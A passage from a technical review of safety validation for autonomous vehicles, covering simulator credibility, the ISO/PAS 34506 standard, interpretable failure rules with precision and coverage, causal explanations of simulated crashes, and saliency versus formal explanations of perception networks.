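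$$P_{real}(\text{failure}) \le P_{sim}(\text{failure}) + \alpha.$$

This resembles the previous bound, but $\alpha$ counts only extra failures. For the simulator that is a millimetre off, $\alpha$ could be zero. But someone still has to justify the value of $\alpha$ with real data.

Running more simulations does not make up for an error in the simulator, and can even lower the confidence that the results hold in reality. Vincent and colleagues also give a bound for the average cost of a run, where the cost could be a score for dangerous driving. Suppose the share of runs above any given cost is up to two percentage points higher in reality than in simulation. A bound meant to hold with 95% confidence is then guaranteed to hold with only 88% confidence after 100 simulated runs, and with 50% after 1,000. The larger sample gives a tighter bound, which leaves less room for the simulator's error.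 Vincent and colleagues therefore loosen the bound by an amount that depends on the assumed error.

Another approach measures the simulator's error in metres. If the simulated gap between two cars is never wrong by more than one metre, a simulated gap of three metres guarantees a real gap of at least two. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers drove a car through tests on a track and then simulated each test five times. On a measure that covers both distance and timing, the worst deviations between the real and simulated trajectories were about 5 to 11 metres or seconds. With errors that large, a simulated gap of three metres doesn't guarantee any real gap, and the researchers concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough for guarantees.

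A single worst-case error bound can be too pessimistic, since a simulator may be accurate on a straight road and poor in a hard turn. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) therefore lets the bound vary with the system's state and control input. The bound holds with a stated probability, and the chances of being wrong add up across variables. If ten variables each have a 1% chance of a wrong bound, all ten bounds hold with a probability of at least 90%.

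Testers can also use an imperfect simulator to get more out of a few real tests, as *Sim2Val* (2025) does. The method needs pairs of tests, with the same situation in simulation and in reality:

$$\hat{\mu}_{real} = \bar{y} - \beta(\bar{x} - \mu_{sim}).$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average result of the real tests, $\bar{x}$ is the average of the matching simulations, $\mu_{sim}$ is the average over a much larger set of simulations, and $\beta$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose 100 real turns have an average gap of 3.4 metres. The matching simulations average 3.2 metres, but 100,000 simulated turns average 3.0 metres. The 100 turns were probably easier than usual, so with $\beta = 1$ the estimate drops from 3.4 to 3.2 metres.

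If the simulator overstates every gap by the same amount, the error cancels out. The simulator's usefulness depends on how closely its results correlate with the real ones. With a correlation of 0.9, about 19 real tests combined with simulation can be as informative as 100 real tests alone. But the simulator doesn't help much to estimate a failure rate of one in a million, because a few hundred real tests will almost certainly contain no failures to compare.

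### The same tests on a real car

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares a small model car with its digital copy on the same tests. The car had to follow a lane around an indoor track and avoid two obstacles, using one of two driving systems. The end-to-end system is a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The modular system finds obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path around them.

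Besides pure simulation and fully real tests, the team used two hybrids. In one, the real car drove around the track but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, known as mixed reality, the car used its real sensors and the software inserted simulated objects into their data. The number of failed runs varied widely:

| Test | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
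|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulator missed real failures and produced false ones. On the harder course, it missed every failure of the modular system, and it made the end-to-end system fail every time, although that system drove the real car without trouble. In the unfamiliar room, it missed all the failures of the end-to-end system, probably because the simulated scenery didn't reproduce the change of surroundings.

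The team then gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles. It completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so the earlier failures came from perception.

The simulated physics was inaccurate too. In left turns, the simulated car's turning radius was 0.81 metres (45%) smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. With perception excluded, this error did not change the result of any run, so an assessor who prioritised the largest physical error would have fixed the wrong problem.

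Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in all three rows, but the samples are small. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 16% to 84%, so equal counts don't show that the rates are equal. The car was also a small-scale model, and the simulator's graphics were not fully photorealistic. The team expects similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though the problems may be larger or smaller.

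On an easier course, neither system failed in any of the four settings. If the team had used only that course, the simulator would have looked perfect. A useful comparison therefore has to include tests that the car only just passes or fails.

### How a credibility assessment works

A credibility assessment examines whether a simulator is good enough for a particular purpose. For the left turn, it could go as follows:

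1. Engineers define the intended use. They might want to show that the planning software keeps at least two metres from oncoming cars at dry junctions in daylight. Finding faults requires less accuracy than estimating a crash rate, since engineers can check each fault on the real car.
2. They repeat a sample of the simulated tests on a track or compare them with road data. Recorded images are enough to check a camera model. They are not enough for a claim about the whole turn, because a recording does not change when the car acts differently. The comparison also needs different data from those that engineers used to tune the simulator.
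3. They choose error measures that matter for the claim. Here these could be the error in the smallest gap and the number of tests that the car passes in simulation but fails on the track. Realistic images matter only if they change how the car drives.
4. They estimate the uncertainty. Repeating a simulation reduces random variation but not a systematic error. If 59 independent paired tests include no case of false confidence, testers can claim with 95% confidence that such cases make up less than about 5% of tests like these. If the simulated gap is 2.3 metres and the error could be half a metre, the two-metre requirement remains unproven.
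5. They set the limits of validity. This assessment would not cover rain or darkness, and a new camera, retrained software or an update to the simulator could make some of the comparisons out of date.

The last step is the most awkward because engineers need simulation most for situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, where they have the least real data. Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their review that UN guidelines recommend that developers justify any extrapolation beyond the scenarios they have compared. The review also says that Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating programme, allows idealised perception in its virtual tests. Tests that use it can support claims about how a car responds to an obstacle it has detected, but not about whether it will detect the obstacle.

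Research practice lags behind this procedure. The review sorts most error measures into four families: sensors and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies used measures from more than one family, and three used all four. Unlike the model-car experiment, most studies therefore could not have traced an error in the sensor model through to a crash.

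### The new ISO standard

On 7 October 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first internationally agreed way to judge a simulator for automated driving, ISO/PAS 34506:2026. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard.

The announcement followed on 5 November. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the work with an international group of experts. Transport Canada also funded the underlying research.

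The standard sets out criteria and procedures for qualifying a "virtual test environment", its term for the whole simulation setup. Qualification covers how the environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. The scope published by ISO (2026) includes open-loop tests, in which the car's actions do not affect what it senses next, and closed-loop tests, in which they do.

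The same scope excludes validating individual models, such as sensor or vehicle dynamics models, and evaluating the driving system itself. A developer therefore needs separate evidence that the camera model is accurate. In the model-car experiment, inaccurate simulated sensing misled the testers. Qualification can support an application for type approval under UN Regulation No. 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements. The approval authority still has to judge whether the remaining error is small enough for the claim in question.

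Newer kinds of simulator may need further rules. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, which develops automated driving software and contributed to the standard, told Highways News that he looked forward to seeing it cover the latest simulation methods. Some of these use neural networks trained on recordings of real driving to generate sensor data. Images that closely match the recording along the original route may still be wrong when the simulated car takes a different one.

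Regulators have not settled some of the same questions for virtual testing of vehicles in general. At a workshop in May 2026, regulators and industry representatives listed matters that still required agreement, including uncertainties, safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills auditors need (UNECE, *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, 2026).

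## Describing groups of failures in interpretable rules

Even with a trustworthy simulator, testers receive failures one run at a time. If a simulated left turn lasts five seconds and the search sets four disturbances every tenth of a second, a single crash is recorded as a table of 200 numbers. Most of them probably had nothing to do with the crash, but testers can't tell which from the table. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021), a doctoral thesis, describes this as a weakness of black-box sampling, which produces examples of failures but no high-level description of them.

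Collecting more examples doesn't help much. Five hundred crashes may be five hundred versions of the same crash, as when the agent in the truck experiment kept repeating one kind of collision. A list of crashes also doesn't show the full range of conditions in which the car crashes. If it crashes when the oncoming vehicle is 31.4 metres away, an assessor can't tell whether it would also crash at 33 metres. And developers can retrain the software until it passes every run on the list without fixing the weakness that caused the crashes.

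A rule such as "the car crashes when the other driver accelerates hard twice in a row" also covers runs that nobody has simulated. An assessor can test the rule by simulating a thousand new runs that fit the description and counting the crashes.

### Searching for a rule directly

Corso and Kochenderfer's algorithm proposes a rule about the disturbances, simulates runs that satisfy it, and uses the results to propose better rules. A grammar determines which STL formulas the algorithm can build. A simplified grammar for the left turn could be

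$$\psi \to \Box_{[i,j]}\,\mu \;\mid\; \Diamond_{[i,j]}\,\mu \;\mid\; \psi \wedge \psi \;\mid\; \psi \vee \psi, \qquad \mu \to (a = \text{value}).$$

The algorithm starts with $\psi$ and keeps replacing each symbol with one of its options until only conditions on the other driver's acceleration $a$ remain. One possible result is $\Box_{[3,4]}(a = \text{major acceleration})$, which means the other driver accelerates hard at steps 3 and 4.

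Every part of the grammar has a plain meaning, so a person can put any formula into words. But the search can only find rules that the grammar can express. This grammar has no symbol for the weather, so the search could never find a rule about rain.

The search uses genetic programming, which improves a population of formulas by selection and recombination:

1. Build 1,000 random formulas from the grammar.
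2. For each formula, draw sequences of disturbances that satisfy it, and simulate them.
3. Give each formula a cost, which is low if the runs end in failure and their disturbances are likely in ordinary traffic.
4. Create a new generation from the formulas with the lowest costs. Crossover swaps parts of two formulas, and mutation changes a part of one, such as the time window.
5. Repeat for 30 generations and keep the best formula.

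In step 2, the algorithm constructs disturbances that match the formula, because waiting for a match in ordinary traffic can take too long. If the disturbances occur once in a million turns, each run would need about a million draws. The algorithm works down through the formula to find what has to hold at each moment. For "always", the condition applies to every step in the window. For "eventually", one step is enough, and for "or", one side is enough. The sampler then draws the disturbances from the traffic model, subject to those constraints.

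The cost in step 3 must account for both failures and likelihood. Without likelihood, the search could settle on the kind of absurd crash that plain falsification produces, such as one where a driver floors the accelerator for the whole encounter. Failures must count too, because the best formula would otherwise describe ordinary driving.

### The left-turn and crosswalk results

Corso and Kochenderfer compared their rules with importance sampling, which finds failures but doesn't describe them. In the first left-turn case, 96.8% of the runs that satisfied the rule ended in failure, compared with 0.8% of the runs from importance sampling. In the third case, the figures were 16.4% and 0.18%. They also tested a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Overall, their method found more failures than the baseline, and those failures were more likely to occur.

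The 96.8% figure excludes the computation needed to find the rule. Thirty generations of 1,000 formulas make 30,000 candidates, and each one needs at least one simulated run. That is a reasonable amount of computation for a description that engineers can reuse, but it would be misleading to conclude that the method finds failures 121 times as efficiently.

The rule in the first case describes two major accelerations in a row by the other driver. The traffic model gives each one a probability of 0.001 per step, so an assessor can work out how much this rule contributes to the failure rate:

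$$0.001 \times 0.001 \times 0.968 = 0.000000968,$$

or about 0.97 failures per million encounters. This is a lower bound on the total failure rate in the simulated traffic, because the car may also fail in situations that the rule doesn't describe. No similar calculation is possible for a single failing run, since the exact sequence of disturbances in it will practically never occur again.

The calculation also makes the assumptions easy to find. Multiplying 0.001 by 0.001 treats the two accelerations as independent, although a driver who is accelerating hard will probably still be doing so a moment later. If half of all major accelerations continued into the next step, the two together would occur once in 2,000 encounters instead of once in a million, and the rule would contribute about 484 failures per million, 500 times as many. The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that the accelerations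 happen at two particular steps. If the driver could start at any of 20 steps with the same effect, the contribution would be roughly 20 times as large.

An assessor can check these assumptions against traffic data without knowing anything about the car's software. This may be the rule's most useful feature, more so than its high failure rate.

The third case shows how people can misread such rules. Its formula is in the same language as the first and is no harder to translate, but about five out of six runs that satisfy it end safely. It would be accurate to say that the behavior it describes makes failure more likely, but not that the car fails whenever this behavior occurs. The formula doesn't specify what else has to go wrong, which could involve the distance between the cars or something that the grammar cannot express.

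A weak rule can account for more failures than a strong one if its conditions occur more often. If the conditions of a rule with a 16.4% failure rate occurred once in 1,000 turns, the rule would account for 164 failures per million turns, compared with 0.97 for the double acceleration.

### Precision and coverage

Two numbers show how well a failure description fits. Precision is the share of runs matching the rule that fail. Coverage is the share of all failures that match the rule, which the machine learning literature calls recall:

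$$\text{precision} = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{rule}), \qquad \text{coverage} = P(\text{rule} \mid \text{failure}).$$

The rule for the first left-turn case has a precision of 96.8%, but this doesn't determine its coverage. Either measure can easily be raised to 100% on its own. A rule that matches every run covers all failures, and a rule that matches only one known crash has perfect precision if the simulator always gives the same result.

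Multiplying each number by how often its condition occurs gives the frequency of failures that match the rule, so

$$P(\text{failure}) \times \text{coverage} = P(\text{rule}) \times \text{precision}.$$

For the double acceleration, the right-hand side is 0.97 per million. If the rule covers all failures, this is the total failure rate. If it covers 10%, the total is 9.7 per million, and if it covers 1%, 97 per million. If a developer presents the rule without its coverage, readers can't tell whether it describes the car's main weakness or a small share of its failures.

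Certification needs both numbers because coverage measures the share of failures a restriction would prevent, while precision measures the share of forbidden cases that would have failed. Suppose a car fails in 100 of every million turns. Heavy rain is present in 5% of turns, and 80 of the 100 failures happen in it. The rule "heavy rain" then has a coverage of 80% but a precision of only 0.16%, because 49,920 of the 50,000 rainy turns go well. An engineer looking for a bug would find this rule nearly useless, but it is excellent for an authority, which can remove heavy rain from the ODD, give up 5% of turns, and reduce the failure rate from 100 to about 21 per million. A restriction based on a rule with 97% precision and 1% coverage would forbid almost no safe turns, but would leave the car about as dangerous as before.

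Testers can measure precision fairly easily because they can simulate as many matching runs as they want. They need new runs that the search didn't use, because the search picks the formula with the best score and so tends to pick one whose score is inflated by luck. Suppose the search scores each formula on ten matching runs. A formula whose matching runs fail only half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring ten out of ten, so among 30,000 such formulas, about 29 would score ten out of ten by luck.

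The sampling can also distort the figure if a rule contains "or". For example, one side of the rule might occur once in 1,000 turns and never lead to a crash, while the other occurs once in a million turns and always does. If the sampler picks each side half the time, half of the runs will crash, but in traffic only about 0.1% of the turns matching the rule would.

Coverage is harder to measure because testers need failures in the proportions in which they occur. At one failure in a million turns, collecting 100 failures takes about 100 million ordinary runs. Weighted runs from importance sampling can reduce this number, but if the sampling misses a kind of failure, such as the motorcycle without lights, the rule's coverage looks better than it is. Failures that a search algorithm finds are even less suitable, particularly if the same algorithm produced the rule.

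### Learning rules from labelled runs

Testers can also obtain a rule by simulating many runs, labeling each one as a pass or a failure, and having an algorithm look for conditions that separate the two groups. The data then include failures that the rule misses, so testers can calculate both precision and coverage, at least for those runs.

A decision tree is the most familiar result. Each node tests one condition, such as whether the oncoming car is closer than 30 metres, and each path ends in a verdict of failure or no failure. Each path to a failure is a rule. The conditions can also be STL formulas about a whole run, such as whether the other driver brakes in the first two seconds. A path through such a tree joins the formulas, or their negations, into one longer formula.

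Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, in *Active Learning Omnivariate Decision Trees for Fault Diagnosis in Robotic Systems*, use the decision tree to help choose tests. After a first batch spread evenly over the possible inputs, the algorithm looks for the test whose result is most uncertain. This is usually a test close to one with the opposite result, or far from any test with the same result. If the car crashes at a distance of 30 metres and passes at 40, a run at 35 metres is more informative than another at 30. The algorithm runs the new tests, rebuilds the tree and repeats.

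The questions in the tree also resemble conditions in program code. An ordinary decision tree compares one variable at a time with a constant. Hutchison and colleagues add comparisons between two variables, and conditions on their sums and products. For instance, a program might fail when an array's width times its height exceeds the memory limit. The researchers chose these forms based on nearly a decade of testing more than 20 autonomous systems.

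The method was tried on bugs from a self-driving cargo vehicle, a small ground robot called Husky, and ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. For one ArduPilot bug, the tree checked whether the flight mode was 2, whether a roll setting was below about 4,500, and whether that setting exceeded the maximum angle. These checks closely matched the code the developers had changed to fix the bug.

The trees needed 35–50% fewer tests than an older method that lists suspicious values for each variable, and they were more accurate in all but two cases. In one exception, the failure occurred unless two inputs were the sine and cosine of the same angle, a relationship neither method could detect. The other involved nine variables, which may have been too many for the trees.

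These results come from small Python functions that reproduce the bugs, written after inspecting the code or the bug reports. Each tree could therefore be checked against a known answer, which is rarely available for a real failure. But the method searches for faults that a programmer could have written as a condition, and a neural network that fails to detect motorcycles against a low sun may contain no such condition.

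Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, deals with systems that take too long to simulate thousands of times. One of them, a network traffic controller, needs about four and a half minutes per run. The method trains a surrogate, a fast model that predicts how far each run will be from failing:

1. The surrogate predicts a margin for a new test, where a negative margin means failure.
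2. The algorithm adds and subtracts the surrogate's typical error. If the prediction is 8 and the error is 2, the margin should be between 6 and 10, so the algorithm records a pass without running the simulation.
3. If the prediction is −1, the range goes from −3 to 1 and includes both verdicts. The algorithm then runs the real simulation and retrains the surrogate with the result.
4. At the end, another algorithm learns "if–then" rules from all the recorded verdicts.

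In a comparison on 12 requirements, the best version of the method recorded the wrong verdict for 1.43% of tests on average. This error is small for an engineer looking for bugs, but an assessor would still want to know which verdicts came from the simulator and which from the surrogate, since a rule learned from both looks the same as one learned from simulations alone.

Across 16 requirements, the rules averaged 83% accuracy, 72% precision and 88% coverage. But Jodat had to leave out six models because their requirements either never failed or failed in every test. A car close to approval should almost never fail, so the averages don't show how well the method would work for it.

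The thesis also shows how an expert can use a readable rule to find a flaw in a requirement. The autopilot of a De Havilland Beaver was supposed to reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. According to one rule, it failed when the pitch wheel pointed the nose well down and the throttle stayed at or below 0.1 for the first 300 seconds. But the pilot has to set the throttle high enough, and the aircraft can't climb with its nose pointing down, according to its handbook. The requirement had left out a condition, so the autopilot was not at fault, and Jodat calls such failures spurious.

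Labelling such a test "unrealistic" requires some care in certification, because a pilot can leave the throttle too low in a real aircraft, and the label gives the developer of a failing system a convenient explanation. Jodat notes that the rule can also help engineers build safeguards against this pilot error. The rule gives an assessor a specific statement about the throttle to check against the handbook.

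### How well learned formulas fit

In *Interpretable Early Failure Detection via Machine Learning and Trace Checking-based Monitoring*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) learn STL formulas from records of systems that failed and systems that did not. Like Corso and Kochenderfer, they use genetic programming, but their formulas describe sensor readings before a failure rather than disturbances in the environment. These formulas can warn of a failure but do not necessarily describe its cause.

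The algorithm takes one failing record at a time, adds slightly noisy copies of it, and looks for a formula that is false early in the record and becomes true before the failure. The formula must also stay false for nearly all healthy records. Formulas that pass go into a pool, and a match with any of them triggers an alarm. On later passes, the algorithm cuts off each failing record just before the first alarm, so new formulas have to detect the problem earlier.

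The results vary with the data. "Earlier formulas" are those from the genetic programming method that Brunello and colleagues set out to improve:

| Rules | Data | Share of test cases that fail | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunello and colleagues | Hard drives in a data centre | 0.4% | 87% | 47% |
| Earlier formulas | Simulated jet engines | 39% | 98% | 64% |
| Brunello and colleagues | Simulated jet engines | 39% | 92% | 86% |
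| Brunello and colleagues | Simulated chemical plant | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Jodat | 16 requirements for control and network systems | Varies | 72% | 88% |

None of these systems is an autonomous car, but the hard drives are the closest to a certification problem because the data are real and failures are rare. The formulas caught about 40 of the 86 failing drives and raised only about six false alarms among 23,313 healthy ones. An engineer who saw only the alarms could overrate the formulas, because nearly nine in ten alarms were right but more than half of the failures came without warning.

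The perfect score for the chemical plant is weak evidence of how well the method would do elsewhere. Other methods had already reached 100% on the same data, so the task was apparently easy.

The formulas' 92% precision on the jet engines depends on the unusually high share of failing engines in the test set. An engine counted as failing if it had used up at least 70% of its life, and 39 of the 100 engines had. The formulas raised false alarms for 5% of the others. If only one engine in 1,000 were failing, the same formulas would raise about 50 false alarms per 1,000 engines and at most one correct alarm. Precision would fall to under 2%, while coverage would stay at 86%.

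The same problem affects any rule that testers evaluate on a set with many failures. Hutchison and colleagues made sure that at least 10% of their test inputs failed and at least 10% passed, then used balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight. This is a fair way to compare two methods, but it doesn't show what share of matching turns would end in a crash on the road. Jodat drew test inputs at random from the full range of each variable, so those values also occurred at different rates than they do in use.

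For a certification claim, testers would have to recalculate precision with realistic frequencies, using the false alarm rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{c\,p}{c\,p + f\,(1-p)},$$

where $c$ is the coverage, $f$ is the share of safe runs that match the rule and $p$ is the overall failure rate. At a failure rate of one in a million, a rule with 86% coverage has to match fewer than one in a million safe runs to reach a precision of 50%. Confirming such a low $f$ takes millions of runs, as with any other rare event.

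### Short rules and faithful rules

A simplified left turn shows why short rules tend to be inaccurate. Suppose the turning car never waits and needs three seconds to clear the lane. An oncoming car at distance $d$ and constant speed $v$ hits the turning car if $d < 3v$. Distances are uniformly distributed between 20 and 60 metres, and speeds between 10 and 14 metres per second.

| Rule for a crash | Precision | Coverage |
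|---|---|---|
| Distance below 30 metres | 100% | 62.5% |
| Distance below 42 metres | 73% | 100% |
| Distance below 30 metres, or below 36 metres at a speed of at least 12 | 100% | 81% |
| Distance below three times the speed | 100% | 100% |

With a single threshold, the tester must either miss some crashes or include some safe turns. A second threshold improves the fit, and more would improve it further, but the rule becomes a list of special cases that approximates a sloping line in steps. The last rule is short and exact because its language allows distance to be compared with speed. The richer questions in the trees of Hutchison and colleagues have this advantage.

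A richer language doesn't always improve results. When Brunello and colleagues allowed formulas to compare two signals, the results for the jet engines became slightly worse at first because the algorithm had many more formulas to search. Accuracy recovered only after other improvements to the search.

Designers also choose how much accuracy to give up for a readable explanation. The tree algorithm of Hutchison and colleagues stops dividing a group once it contains fewer than five tests, then removes branches to leave the simplest tree whose performance is within one standard deviation of the best. Hutchison and colleagues expect small groups to reflect noise more often than real behaviour. This makes sense for debugging, but in a safety assessment a group of four strange crashes may be the most important finding, so testers should list the failures that the simplified tree no longer covers.

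Brunello and colleagues mostly let the pool of formulas grow instead. Accuracy generally improved as the pool grew, with smaller gains over time. For the chemical plant, the algorithm kept adding formulas even though the score was already perfect. A reviewer may be able to read each formula but not hundreds of them together. A single STL formula can also be long, since the algorithm allows up to 17 levels of nested operations.

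Even a short formula can be hard to judge. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) found that people who checked policies written in STL had an average accuracy of only 65%. Hutchison and colleagues argue that their trees are readable because the trees resemble the faulty code, but they did not test whether engineers find bugs faster with them.

Testers can give the assessor a short rule for the main group of failures, along with the rule's precision and coverage and the failing runs it leaves out. If the rule covers 62.5% of crashes, as in the first row of the left-turn table, the assessor can also see the other 37.5%, and the developer has to fix them, describe them with another rule or argue that the risk is acceptable.

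## Explaining why a single failure happened

A failure description can predict crashes without identifying their cause. Suppose the turning car crashes more often on wet roads. The water may reduce the tyres' grip, so the car takes longer to cross the lane, or the rain may leave drops on the camera lens. Both explanations fit the rule "wet road" equally well, but better tyres would fix only the first problem. Engineers can find out which is right by re-simulating one crash with the same wet road but a clean lens.

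Actual causality is a theory about the causes of particular events. Its basic method is to rerun a past event with one thing changed. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) introduced the theory as a way to explain failures of autonomous vehicles. More familiar causal models use statistics to predict what generally leads to what, so they are little help in explaining a crash that has happened once.

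### Sufficient and necessary explanations

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) shows that engineers need different explanations to reproduce a failure than to avoid it. Let $V$ be the set of all elements in the failing scene, such as the obstacles on a track, and let $R(S)$ be the result of a run with only the elements in $S$ present.

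- A sufficient explanation is a set $S$ with $R(S) = R(V)$, where no smaller part of $S$ gives the same result. These elements alone reproduce the failure.
- A necessary explanation is a set $N$ with $R(V \setminus N) \neq R(V)$, where removing any smaller part of $N$ leaves the result unchanged. Taking these elements away avoids the failure.

Suppose the car crashes during a left turn in which the oncoming driver speeds up, a parked van blocks part of the view, and the sun is low. Engineers rerun the turn with every combination:

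| Elements present | Result |
|---|---|
| All three | Crash |
| Driver speeds up, van | Crash |
| Driver speeds up, low sun | Crash |
| Van, low sun | No crash |
| Any one alone, or none | No crash |

The sufficient explanations are {driver, van} and {driver, sun}. The necessary ones are {driver} and {van, sun}. Removing the van alone doesn't help, because the sun still hides the oncoming car. To get more test cases, an engineer can keep the driver and the van and vary everything else. Engineers can't control the other driver, so to prevent the crash they have to make the car cope with both the van and the sun.

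Yaacov and colleagues say that a "sufficient" set leads to failure even if the other elements change, but the definition requires only that it does so when all the others are removed. In an example from *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), obstacles 7, 8 and 9 reproduce a crash by themselves, but removing only obstacle 0 from the full scene avoids the crash, even though 7, 8 and 9 are still there. Presumably the remaining obstacles then cause the car to take a safer path.

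The method also counts a failure as avoided if the car hits a different obstacle instead, so a set can count as necessary even if removing it only changes what the car hits. Anyone calling the removal a repair should first check that the car finishes the course.

### Finding an explanation by simulation

With 18 obstacles to consider, there are 262,144 possible sets, too many to simulate. Yaacov and colleagues use a shortcut to find a necessary explanation:

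1. Rerun the crash and list the obstacles that the car observed and that engineers could move.
2. Remove random groups of these obstacles and simulate each altered scene. The experiments used 50 such runs.
3. Keep the groups whose removal changed the result, unless they contain a smaller group that also did. Each obstacle gets a responsibility score of $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the smallest remaining group that contains it. In the left turn, the driver would score 1, and the van and the sun ½ each.
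4. Remove the obstacle with the highest score, then the top two, and so on until the result changes.
5. Search the removed obstacles for a smaller set that is enough.

The scores only determine the order of the search. If they are poor, the search takes longer but still ends with a valid explanation, provided the car doesn't crash on an empty track.

The team tested the method on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, with 15 to 19 obstacles per scene and a neural network driving the car. They barred the method from removing the obstacle the car hit, since that would be a trivial answer. The method needed fewer runs on average than an exhaustive search in every setting, but the size of the reduction varied. On one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, the average fell from 301 runs to 76. On a MetaDrive curve with 19 obstacles, it fell only from 340 to 324.

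They also used the explanations to look for a similar scene without the original failure, moving only the obstacles in a necessary set. With 400 runs per crash, both this method and moving obstacles at random succeeded every time in LiteRacer, but the explanations helped find smaller changes. On a narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles, the average change was 0.42 with the explanations, compared with 1.03 for random changes and 0.67 for DeCaF, an earlier method that learns a model from past runs. In MetaDrive, which was harder, the new method also succeeded more often than the other two.

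Elimelech and colleagues searched for sufficient explanations of 32 LiteRacer crashes. In scenes with 15 obstacles, the typical explanation contained three. Finding it took a median of 1,152 runs with an exhaustive search and 399 with the best version of the guided search. They warn against including obstacles that the car never observed before it crashed, and against treating a rerun that ends in a different crash as a reproduction of the original.

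All these experiments used stationary obstacles and simulations without randomness. In traffic, deleting one car changes how the drivers behind it behave, so the rerun differs in more than one way. The explanations also cover only elements of the scene, so they can show that the van mattered, but not whether the software failed to detect the oncoming car or detected it and misestimated its speed. To find that out, engineers have to intervene inside the system, as Lambertenghi's team did when they gave the model car the true positions of the obstacles and its failures disappeared.

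### Maps and approximations of a perception network

If the fault lies in perception, engineers may want to know which parts of an image led the network to its answer. A saliency map shows this by colouring each pixel according to its influence on the output. The simplest version uses the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how much the score $f$ changes when pixel $x_i$ changes slightly.

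Gradients can miss important pixels. Suppose the score for "motorcycle" rises as the headlight gets brighter, but levels off at half brightness. In a photo with a bright headlight the gradient there is zero, even though the headlight produced the score. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank image $x^0$ to the photo $x$:

$$a_i = (x_i - x^0_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x^0 + t(x - x^0)\big)\,dt.$$

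The values $a_i$ add up to the difference between the two images' scores.

A local approximation treats the network as a black box. The software covers random patches of the photo, records the score each time, and fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of the visible patches. Suppose the score is 0.8 if the headlight or the front wheel is visible, and 0.1 if both are covered. With equal weight on all four combinations, the best-fitting sum assigns 0.35 to each part. It predicts that covering the headlight alone will lower the score by 0.35, but the score doesn't change. The prediction is wrong because either part is enough, as with the van and the sun, and a weighted sum can't represent that relationship.

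An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network computed. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, mention two kinds of test. Infidelity compares the predicted effect of covering a set of pixels $H$ with the real effect:

$$\mathbb{E}_H\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in H} a_i - \big(f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } H})\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

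The squared error is $0.35^2$, or about 0.12, for the headlight alone but zero for both parts together, so a test that covers only large areas would miss the mistake. A deletion test covers the pixels in order of importance and checks how quickly the score falls, while an insertion test starts with a blank image and uncovers them. However, a photo with grey squares on it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop because of the squares themselves rather than what they hide.

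A map can also be faithful and look reasonable even when the network is wrong. If the network missed a motorcycle, the map may highlight the area where the motorcycle was without showing why the network classified the motorcycle as road.

### Explanations with guarantees

Marques-Silva (2024), in *An Overview of Symbolic Explainability*, objects that most of the best-known explanation methods are heuristic and offer no guarantee of rigour, and questions whether they belong in safety-critical systems at all. Logic-based methods offer a proof instead. An abductive explanation is a set of pixels $X$ that fixes the network's answer:

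$$\text{for all } x' \in \Omega(x): \quad \text{if } x'_i = x_i \text{ for every } i \in X, \text{ then } f(x') = f(x).$$

Here $f$ is the class the network chooses, and $\Omega(x)$ contains all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount. If the pixels in $X$ keep their values, no permitted change to the others can alter the chosen class.

This is stronger sufficiency than the simulator provides, because the proof covers every permitted value of the other pixels, while the simulation covers only an empty track. It also links "why" to "why not". Marques-Silva describes a duality in which every minimal set that secures the answer shares at least one feature with every minimal set that could change it. The simulated crash does not fit this duality, because {0} and {7, 8, 9} share no elements.

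The usual algorithm starts with every pixel fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, a verifier checks whether some permitted change could now alter the answer, and if so, the algorithm fixes the pixel again. According to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), the number of checks therefore grows in proportion to the size of the input, and each check is an NP-complete problem, which no known method can always solve quickly. *VeriX* (2022) applies an algorithm of this kind to TaxiNet's taxiing images, shrunk to 27 by 54 pixels, so it needs up to 1,458 checks per image. A high-definition frame has about 2.07 million pixels, so at one second per check it would take 24 days, and each check would be harder.

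The proofs unexpectedly showed that the taxiing network relied on the bottom middle of the image as well as on the white lines.

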